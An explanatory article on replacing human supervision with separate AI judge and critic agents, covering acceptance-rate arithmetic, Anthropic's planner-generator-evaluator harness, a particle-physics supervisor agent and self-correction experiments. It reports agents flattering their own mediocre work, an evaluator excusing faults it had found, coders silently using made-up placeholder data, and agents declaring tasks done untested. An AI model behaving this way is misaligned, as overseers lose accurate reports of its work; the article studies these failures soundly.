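# Using Separate AI Agents to Produce and Judge Work in Place of Human Supervision

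## What a human supervisor does and how agents divide the job

In some AI systems, one agent produces a piece of work and another judges it. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, an answer to a question or a report. The judging agent does part of a human supervisor's job, so the work can go through several rounds of correction, or straight into use, without a person reading every step.

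Each agent runs on a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as summarising and translating. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. The input, called the prompt, may be a question, an instruction or a file. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, including the prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the model has opened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that models recall the contents of the window less accurately as it fills. The company defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result,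 and uses it to choose the next step.

One model can act as two agents because it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it carries notes over. The software opens two conversations, gives each its own prompt, and passes files between them.

### The five jobs of a supervisor

A human supervisor has five jobs: saying what is wanted, checking the work, explaining faults, deciding whether to accept the work, and answering for the result. Suppose the manager of a shop asks a programmer for a web page where customers can change their delivery address. The manager first says what the page should do and what counts as finished. When the page is ready, the manager tries it and finds that it accepts an address with no postcode. The manager explains the fault well enough for the programmer to fix it, and eventually decides that the page can go live. If parcels then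 go astray, the manager has to explain this to the owner and put it right.

An agent can check work, explain what is wrong with it, and decide whether it passes. In a system that Anthropic built for writing whole applications, one agent clicks through the running program as a user would, writes up the bugs, and fails the work if it scores below a threshold. An agent can only partly take over the job of saying what is wanted. A planning agent in the same system expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, but a person still has to want something and write the request, and the planner has to fill in whatever the person left out.

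A supervisor is accountable for the result, which means facing consequences such as a lost customer or a lawsuit. Agents cannot take over this part of the job, because a language model has nothing to lose from either. Whoever chose to rely on the agent's verdict remains accountable, whether or not they read the work.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will also require human oversight of systems it classes as "high-risk". Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An agent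 could add a third check but could not replace either person. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, says these rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. An agent that reviews ordinary business software would normally fall outside that list, so the company using it can divide the jobs as it likes.

A person responsible for all of these jobs may still do only some of them. Bengio and colleagues use "human in the loop" to mean that people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out. Someone with that power can approve everything without reading it. Article 14 warns overseers about automation bias, a milder form of this problem, which is the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

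### Generator, judge and critic

One agent, the generator, produces the work, and another, the judge, accepts, rejects or scores it. A critic is a judge that also writes down the faults it finds so that the generator can revise the work. Many papers call the generator a "solver" and the judge a "verifier" or "evaluator".

Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome that a researcher can measure both agents against, such as the known solution of an equation or whether a program crashes. When there is no such answer, as with the look of a web page or the quality of a summary, researchers usually use human opinion instead.

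Developers began using models as judges largely because human judging does not scale. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it is slow and expensive, and that human judges disagree with one another. Older automatic scores, which use fixed rules to compare a text with a reference answer, are cheap but work poorly for open-ended tasks. A language model can apply a written marking scheme to any number of texts.

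The survey gives the simplest kind of judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here J is the judging model, x is the work, C is whatever else the judge receives (the request, a marking scheme, a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. This judge decides from x and C alone. A more active judge takes an action, such as running the code or looking up a source, adds the result to the information it already has, and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict. You et al. reserve the term "agent-as-a-judge" for the active kind, in which at least one step must obtain evidence, test a particular point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. A judge that only scores the same work a second time does not qualify.

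### Degrees of separation

The formula shows that a developer can separate a judge from a generator in the model J, the context C, or both. The five arrangements used in practice are listed here roughly from least to most separate.

| Arrangement | What the judge shares with the generator | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The weights and the whole context | Only the request to review |
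| Fresh session | The weights | The judge receives the finished work but not the conversation that led to it |
| Different instructions | The weights | The judge has its own prompt, such as a marking scheme or an order to look for faults |
| Different model | Perhaps some of the training | The weights |
| Different information | Possibly the weights, possibly not | The judge has evidence that the generator lacked, such as the result of a test |

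The arrangements are not listed in order of usefulness, and they can be combined freely. For example, a different model can read the generator's entire conversation, and a model reviewing its own work in the same conversation can receive new test results.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried two versions of a fresh session. In one, the judge received the original request and the finished work, and in the other it received only the work. Song likens the second version to code review by someone who did not write the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that moving from the same conversation to the work alone changes two things at once, because the judge loses both the request and the history. Without the request, a judge can still find a false statement in a report, but it cannot tell whether the report answers the right question.

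A "different model" can also be more or less closely related to the generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, distinguish judges in the generator's own model family, meaning one developer's line of models that share much of their training, from judges outside it. For example, a large Llama 3 model judging a small one is in the same family, but a Llama 3 model judging a Qwen3 model is not. Changing the model also doesn't supply missing evidence. If the question is whether a program saved a file, two unrelated models reading the same transcript may both lack the fact needed to answer it.

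Role names don't reliably show how a system divides the job, because the programmer, reviewer and quality manager in a diagram may all be one model given three different prompts. Most multi-agent systems are built this way, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which also explains why the extra agents may add little. Each agent can be described as a base model with a prompt and a set of tools. If every agent has the same base model, a single agent can play all the roles in one conversation by taking up each prompt in turn. The model then receives the same prompts and history as it would in the group, so it produces the same transcript, provided that the tools behave predictably and any random choices match. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, run mainly on the small model GPT-4o-mini, the single agent performed about as well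 as the group. It also cost less, because it did not have to reprocess the shared text for every role.

That argument is limited because it assumes that the single agent works from the same history as the separate agents did, and a judge in a fresh session does not have the generator's history. Such a judge is separate from the generator even though their weights are identical, and experiments are needed to show whether this separation helps. The tests also measured how well the systems completed tasks, not how many errors a reviewer catches.

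Judging systems have the same problem with labels. You et al. found that one role name could stand for a prompt describing a character, a fixed sequence of steps, an ordinary program that checks whether the other agents agree, or a component with its own tools. To know how separate a judge is, we have to find out which model runs it and what that model receives.

### True and false acceptance

A judge can reject good work, and it can accept bad work. Two rates capture this. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct work that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts. Take an invented case in which a generator gives 100 answers and 60 of them are correct:

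| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers, a true acceptance rate of 90%, and 18 of the 40 incorrect answers, a false acceptance rate of 45%. Of the 72 answers it accepts, 75% are correct, compared with 60% before judging. Lu and colleagues call this 15-percentage-point increase the verifier gain.

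The share of verdicts that are right, which is 76% here, is misleading on its own. A judge that accepts everything filters out nothing, yet it will score 90% on that measure if the generator is right nine times out of ten.

The quality of the accepted work also depends on the generator. If p is the share of the generator's work that is correct, TAR the true acceptance rate and FAR the false acceptance rate, then

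share of accepted work that is correct = (p × TAR) / (p × TAR + (1 − p) × FAR)

On a harder set of questions, the generator might get only 20 out of 100 right. If the same judge still accepts 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, it will accept 18 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. This raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 33%, but two thirds of the accepted answers are still wrong.

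If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the accepted work will be better than the unfiltered work whenever the judge's TAR is even slightly higher than its FAR.

### Two claims

The improvement claim is that separating the generator from the judge gives better results. Anthropic makes this claim about the application-building system, reporting that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, and that giving the judging to a separate agent was "a strong lever" against this. The replacement claim is that the separate judge can replace human review, so a person can stop reading the work.

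Showing that a judge improves a generator's output does not show that the judge can replace a human reviewer. Adding the judge is an improvement over the generator alone if the judge's TAR is higher than its FAR, but showing that it can replace a person requires comparing it with that person. Suppose that a human reviewer of the 100 answers in the table would have accepted 57 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so that 57 of the 61 accepted answers, or 93%, would have been correct. Adding the judge to an unreviewed generator raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 60% to 75%, but replacing the human reviewer with the judge lowers it from 93% to 75%.

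Real reviewers may do much worse than this invented one, and an agent may well beat them on some kinds of work. The claim that agents can replace human supervisors could therefore be true, but it needs separate evidence from people and agents judging the same work against the same ground truth. Even equal error rates would not fully settle the question, because one judge's four mistakes might be cosmetic while another's might take down a payment system.

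A system that shows the benefit of a separate judge can itself depend on human supervision. In Anthropic's system, the judging agent was lenient at first, and would identify a real problem and then reason its way to approving the work anyway. An engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from the engineer's own, and rewrote its prompt, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable.

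A person who reviews the work can also find faults in the request. When trying out the finished page, the shop manager may realise that customers also need to change their telephone number, which the request left out. A judge that checks the work only against the request as written would pass the page.

None of this counts against using a judge where nobody would have read the work anyway. In that case, a developer only needs to show that adding the judge improves on the generator alone. A judge can also replace only part of the human supervision. You et al. suggest light checks for easy cases, and more tools, more agents or a human reviewer where the evidence is weak. That depends on the judge recognising those cases, because a wrong answer that it accepts with confidence will never reach the human reviewer.

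## How a system of planner, generator and evaluator works through a task

Anthropic's system for writing whole applications has a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which is Anthropic's word for the judge. In this system the judge is also a critic. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an Anthropic engineer, designed the system and describes each stage in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). (A harness is the software around a model that runs its loop and supplies its tools.) The first version ran on a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the evaluator had the same weights as the generator, but it had its own instructions and gathered its own evidence by using the program.

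Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. The application-building system uses only the division of roles, and neither agent's weights change during a run. The work improves because the generator tries again with the evaluator's list of faults in its context.

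### From one sentence to a list of tests

The run that Rajasekaran describes most fully began with a one-sentence request for a program to make retro 2D games. The program was to have a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that represent characters and objects), rules for how things in the game behave, and a mode for playing the finished game.

The planner turned this into a specification of 16 features spread over ten "sprints", or short stretches of work with a defined goal. It added a lot that the request had not mentioned, including animation, music, links for sharing finished games, and an AI assistant for drawing sprites and designing levels. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for places where AI features would fit. The planner also had instructions to describe the product and leave out most of the technical detail, because a wrong detail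 in the specification would carry into everything that followed.

A specification this general is hard to test, since "the user can edit levels" could describe a good editor or a nearly useless one. So before each sprint, the generator writes a proposal for what it will build and how to check that it works. The evaluator checks that the proposal describes the right thing, and the two agents revise it by exchanging files until they agree. Rajasekaran calls the agreed version a sprint contract. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the mouse with the rectangle tool fill the whole rectangle with the selected tile.

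Settling the criteria before any code exists makes it harder for the evaluator to lower the standard later to fit what the generator produced. But the generator helps set the criteria for judging its own work, and anything both agents overlook will go untested.

### Building, testing and revising

The generator builds one feature at a time and checks its own work before handing it over. The evaluator then opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets software operate a web browser. It clicks through the application to check each of the contract's criteria, and also tests the server and the contents of the database. It scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each score has its own pass mark, and a single score below its mark fails the sprint, so good visual design can't make up for a broken feature.

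In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
spec = planner(request)

for each feature in spec:
    contract = generator proposes work and tests
    while evaluator objects to contract:
        contract = generator revises contract

    build = generator builds to contract
    rounds = 1

    repeat:
        scores, faults = evaluator uses the running program
        if every score reaches its pass mark:
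            go on to the next feature
        if rounds == limit:
            stop and report failure
        build = generator fixes faults
        rounds = rounds + 1
```

Rajasekaran mentions no limit on the number of rounds, but a loop like this needs one. The generator may be unable to fix a fault, or the evaluator may keep reporting a fault that does not exist. Either would keep the loop running, at growing cost, until somebody noticed.

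The last version is also not always the best. Before building applications, Rajasekaran used a similar loop to design web pages, running 5 to 15 rounds per design and taking up to four hours. The evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off. Later designs were generally better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the final one, so it makes sense to save every version.

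### The game maker with and without the other agents

For comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same sentence to a single agent working alone.

| System | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The three agents cost about 22 times as much as the single agent and took 18 times as long. The single agent's program looked plausible when Rajasekaran opened it, but the games did not work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the code that defined them had no working connection to the code that ran the game. In the three-agent version, Rajasekaran could move a character around and play, although the character sank into a platform after landing on it and one AI-built level had a wall too high to jump over.

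This striking difference is weak evidence about the evaluator's effect. Each system was run only once, and the person comparing the results had designed the more elaborate system and knew which program came from which. The planner and the budget also changed with the evaluator. A fair test would give a single agent the same 16-feature specification and the same $200, or run the planner and generator without the evaluator. The wording of the instructions may also have made a difference. In the web-page experiment, Rajasekaran gave the marking criteria to both the generator and the evaluator, and even the first designs, before the evaluator had seen them, were noticeably better than designs made without such prompting.

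The evaluator's logs are better evidence, because they record what it found during a single run. It reported that the rectangle tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended, and that the delete key did nothing to a selected object because the code required two conditions and clicking the object met only one. It also found that a command to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The generator had been told to check each sprint before handing it over, so it had missed these faults in its own check. The logs show that the evaluator caught real mistakes, but not how many it missed, so nobody can calculate its false acceptance rate.

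### The person who tuned the evaluator

The evaluator worked this well only after Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its prompt to stop it from excusing the faults it found. In early runs it also tested only the obvious actions, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran also gave the web-page evaluator examples with detailed scores, so that its scores would match Rajasekaran's own preferences.

Rajasekaran reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. This is one engineer's experience, and controlled experiments on self-review are a better guide to how well it generalises. But it suggests that separating the two agents is useful even when they share the same weights, because a developer can prompt the evaluator to mark more harshly without changing the generator's instructions.

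Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*, a trade-press account of the system, concludes that people still matter for calibrating the evaluator at the start and for validating quality. In the game-maker run, a person found the wall that no player could jump over.

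### A newer model and a simpler loop

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was looking for ways to make the system cheaper. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. Dividing a long job into sprints, for example, is based on the assumption that the model would otherwise lose its way.

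Rajasekaran first removed much of the system at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which removal had caused the decline. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the sprints were unnecessary. The planner was still needed, because without it the generator started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it now tested the whole application once the generator had finished, instead of after each sprint.

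Rajasekaran tried the simpler system on a request for a full music-production program that would run in a browser. The run took just under four hours and cost about $124, divided as follows:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
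| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

In its first evaluation, the evaluator praised the design but listed basic features that were missing. Users could not move clips of sound along the timeline, the instruments had no knobs or drum pads, and the effects had no graphical controls. The generator worked for another hour, after which the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording from the microphone, and that users still could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. It mattered that the evaluator could use the program, because a screenshot would have shown a record button and given no reason to doubt that it worked.

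The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The second and third builds, which acted on those evaluations, cost $42.77. If the run had ended after the first build, it would have cost about $72 and taken a little over two hours. The cost of using a judge therefore includes the revisions it prompts as well as the evaluations themselves.

The final program had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran used its built-in agent to put together a short piece of music. The agent was not very good at composing, and the evaluator could do little to improve this. It could test whether the program accepted a melody, but it could not judge the melody's quality because Claude cannot hear.

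Rajasekaran found that the evaluator's value depended on how close a task was to the limit of what the generator could do alone. These applications were near the limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work correctly without help, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on those parts. It was still useful on the harder parts, such as the recording feature.

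This follows from the judge's acceptance rates. In the invented case of 100 answers, the judge rejected 22 wrong answers and 6 correct ones, so most of its rejections would lead to useful repairs. Now suppose that a better generator gets 380 out of 400 answers right. If the judge still accepts 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, it rejects 11 wrong answers and 38 correct ones. Its filtering raises the share of correct answers only from 95% to about 97%, and more than three quarters of its rejections send the generator back to fix answers that were already correct. A newer model may well be a better judge too, which would reduce false alarms, but it would still have few faults to find.

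### An agent in the user's place

Before this system existed, Li, Hammoud and colleagues asked in *CAMEL* (2023) whether an agent could replace the person who steers a chatbot towards finishing a task. In their main example, a person supplies the rough idea of building a stock-trading bot and names two roles. One agent makes the idea more specific. A second, the "AI user", plays a stock trader. It gives one instruction at a time, based on the conversation so far, and decides when the task is done. A third, the "AI assistant", plays a Python programmer and answers each instruction with a solution.

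Li and colleagues ran the conversations on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those Rajasekaran used, and found that the agents had trouble keeping to their roles. Sometimes the assistant agent began giving orders and the user agent obeyed. Sometimes the assistant repeated the instruction back, or promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, occasionally even after remarking that they were stuck in a loop.

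The stopping rules dealt with several of these failures. The AI user could end the conversation with a fixed code word once it considered the task solved. The software ended it if the user gave no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant started giving instructions, if either agent ran out of context, or if the conversation reached 40 messages. The message cap was meant to limit cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length because the model reprocesses the earlier messages at every turn.

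Li and colleagues showed people pairs of solutions to 100 tasks, one from the two agents and one that GPT-3.5-turbo had written in a single attempt. Over 453 responses, people preferred the agents' solution 76.3% of the time and the single attempt 10.4% of the time, and called the rest a draw. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each of the agents' conversations into a final answer and had not edited the single attempts, so some of the preference may be for its editing. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a second agent from the effect of spending more time on the task.

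The AI user worked only from the conversation, so it could ask for a trading bot and declare the job finished without anyone having run the code. Li and colleagues did allow for an additional critic, either an agent or a person, to choose between proposals or give feedback. Rajasekaran's evaluator mainly adds a way to find out whether the program works.

### A supervisor and a coder in particle physics

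In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) called one agent the supervisor and measured how often the resulting work was correct. Their agents analysed public data from ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, to find collisions in which a Higgs boson decayed into two photons. The analysis has five steps: inspecting the data files, converting the data, selecting and preparing the events, separating likely Higgs events from the background with a machine-learning classifier, and sorting the events into categories that make the Higgs signal stand out as clearly as possible.

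At each step the supervisor turns a physicist's request into instructions, and the coder writes a program from them. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the results and any error messages to the supervisor, which either accepts the work or writes new instructions. Both agents use the same model. The standard limit is three corrections, after which the trial counts as a failure. The team allowed five in their largest experiment because they had found that further attempts rarely helped and cost much more.

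An ordinary workflow program, not a planner, runs the five steps in an order that the physicists chose. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) calls this structure fairly rigid and notes that Gendreau-Distler and colleagues put multi-step planning beyond the scope of their system.

The largest experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro and grouped the work into three stages, with 219 trials of each. The agents succeeded in 58% of trials at preparing the data, 88% at separating signal from background, and 74% at sorting events into categories. Success meant matching a reference solution exactly. In 23 of the 175 failures, the program used made-up placeholder data. Such a program can run to the end without an error message, so a supervisor has to check its output as well as whether it crashed.

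The team then tried other models, with clearer instructions for preparing the data. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), the same team in a workshop paper of the same title, give the number of successful trials for each. Nine models succeeded at least once at every step. They make up the first nine rows below, followed by two Claude models that did not:

| Model | Inspect files | Convert data | Prepare events | Separate signal | Sort into categories |
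|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 11/11 | 5/11 | 9/11 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10/10 | 5/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 10/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| Qwen-3 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 2/10 |
| Grok-3 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8/10 | 3/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| o4-mini | 9/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| o3 | 19/20 | 12/20 | 4/20 | 20/20 | 13/20 |
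| GPT-OSS-120B | 54/75 | 15/75 | 51/75 | 63/75 | 60/75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

Most cells have about ten trials, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that success depends heavily on the model. The same loop succeeded in 45 of 53 trials with GPT-5 Mini and in 11 of 50 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The team did not run the coder without the supervisor, so these figures don't measure what the supervisor contributes.

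Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every trial of the first four steps and failed every trial of the fifth. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues publish the log of one failure at that step, in which a Claude Sonnet model acted as both coder and supervisor. The task was to keep adding boundaries between categories until a new boundary improved the statistical significance of the signal by less than 5%. The coder's program ran without errors on the first attempt, the supervisor approved it, and the software recorded a success. The program then failed the comparison with the reference solution because it had produced five boundary values instead of four. The reference solution's list of significances started with the value before any boundary was added, while the program's list started with the value after the first boundary.

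Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since the request asked for the significance "after adding each boundary", which does not obviously include a starting value. Either way, the supervisor was in a poor position to notice the problem, because it had written the coder's instructions and so checked the program against its own reading of what the physicists wanted.

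## Why a model is a poor judge of its own work, and whether a fresh session helps

Whether Rajasekaran's experience with a separate evaluator holds more widely depends on why a model misses its own mistakes. Only one of the three main explanations predicts that a fresh session will help.

Whether a fresh session helps a model judge its own work depends on why the model judges it poorly. Suppose a model writes a program to count working days, and the program wrongly includes Saturdays. The model may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, perhaps because it has the wrong numbering for the days of the week. A fresh session runs on the same weights, so it should miss the mistake too. Or the model may favour text like its own, and so rate the program too highly. A fresh session shouldn't change that either, since the text is the same. Or the conversation may anchor the model, meaning that what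 is already in the context biases later judgments towards agreeing with it. The context contains the program and perhaps a confident explanation of why it works. A fresh session that sees only the program should help, because it removes the explanation and the rest of the conversation.

All three could be true at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

### Early results on self-correction

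In *Self-Refine*, Madaan et al. (2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it, and use the comments to revise it, with no extra training. They tested this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, ranging from writing dialogue to mathematical reasoning. The revised outputs did better than single attempts in both human and automatic evaluations, by about 20 percentage points on average.

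Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported much worse results on reasoning problems. Models struggled to correct their answers without outside feedback, and sometimes their accuracy fell.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate two effects of revising. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects, c, and the share of right answers that it spoils, γ. If p is the share of answers that were right to begin with, then

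share right after revision = p × (1 − γ) + (1 − p) × c

Suppose that revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A generator that starts at 60% accuracy will rise to 66%, but one that starts at 90% will fall to 84%, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. Revision has more room to help with a piece of dialogue, which can nearly always be made a bit better.

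Recent models still change some right answers to wrong ones when they review their own work. *SIRIS* (2026) tested 13 models on whether to keep or abandon recommendations from a faulty simulator, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but got 15 wrong that it had first gotten right, so it gained only one point.

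A model can also judge its own work too harshly. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected a larger share of the errors than any other reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Accuracy did not improve significantly. The generator returned 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged and made the other three wrong. If it had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

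### The same error in two places

These experiments show that self-correction often fails, but they don't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and didn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own output or in a user's message.

In the simplest case, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the planted answer is 3. In one version, the software inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model starts a new reply. If the model corrects the user's mistake but not the same mistake in its own reply, it must have known enough to correct both.

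The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 mathematical word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own output / accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own output, its blind spot is 75%.

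The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models that either had no special training in reasoning or had reasoning switched off. This means that the models were nearly two thirds less able to recover from an error when it was in their own output, not that they missed 64.5% of errors.

Tsui also tried adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's output, which cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. Average accuracy for the 14 models was:

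| Problems | Error in own output | Error in user's message | Error in own output, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of errors in its own output. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had small or even negative blind spots.

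Tsui traces the difference to training data. In several standard datasets for training chatbots, the median example contains no words that often signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical problems even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

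But this experiment measures whether a model notices an error while it is still writing, which is not quite a judge's job, since nobody asked the model to review anything. The errors were also planted. When Tsui took real mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Missing knowledge, which a fresh session cannot supply, probably explains many of the remaining failures, though some may have had other causes.

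### Labels for who is speaking

Chat software labels every piece of text in the context by its source, such as the user, a tool, a stored memory or the model's own thinking. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels account for the blind spot. They planted a wrong claim in the model's thinking, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim under the label of an outside source.

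They tested 12 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The best label in each of those ten added between 23 and 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. Repeating the claim without changing its label barely helped, so the gain did not come just from pointing the model to the right line. General warnings also worked less well than relabeling. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 70% of the time when it appeared as a stored memory, but at most 23% of the time when the prompt told the model to distrust or recheck its earlier reasoning.

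The final answers hardly changed, however. The models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. That may be good enough for a generator, but a critic has to name the fault so that another agent can fix it. The experiment was also small, with 30 problems per combination, and it included only problems where the model had failed to correct the error without an instruction to audit.

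A model can accept a wrong claim even when the claim is labelled as coming from outside. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from a stored memory 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time after a sentence instructing it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. Telling a judge that the work has already passed its checks may therefore remove much of the benefit of a fresh session.

### Cross-Context Review and its correction

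Song tested whether a fresh session helps a model review its own finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all, such as counting Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed the pieces in four ways: once in the original session, a second time in that session with the first review still visible, in a fresh session with only the work, and in a fresh session with the work and the original request.

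These reviewers list faults instead of accepting or rejecting a piece, so Song scores them by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported faults that match a planted error. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. A reviewer could get high recall by complaining about everything, or high precision by reporting only the most obvious fault, so researchers often combine the two measures into one called F1:

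F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports four faults in a piece with five planted errors, and two of the four match planted errors, then precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is about 44%. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so excellent precision can't make up for very poor recall.

Song repeated each kind of review three times on all 30 pieces. The table gives percentages, with F1 calculated for each piece and then averaged:

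| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Single self-review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, work and request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Second look in the same session | 21.0 | 22.7 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

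The fresh session given only the work clearly beat a second look in the same session (p = 0.004, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference). It did not clearly beat a single self-review (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the errors. It scored higher than the fresh session that was also given the request, but that lead narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057), though whether a judge should see the requirements depends on more than this one comparison.

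The first version of the paper made a much broader claim. Song had run statistical tests only on the first run, in which the fresh session given only the work beat all three alternatives, but wrote that this ranking held in every run. While reusing the records in later work, Song found that the fresh session had come first only in that run.

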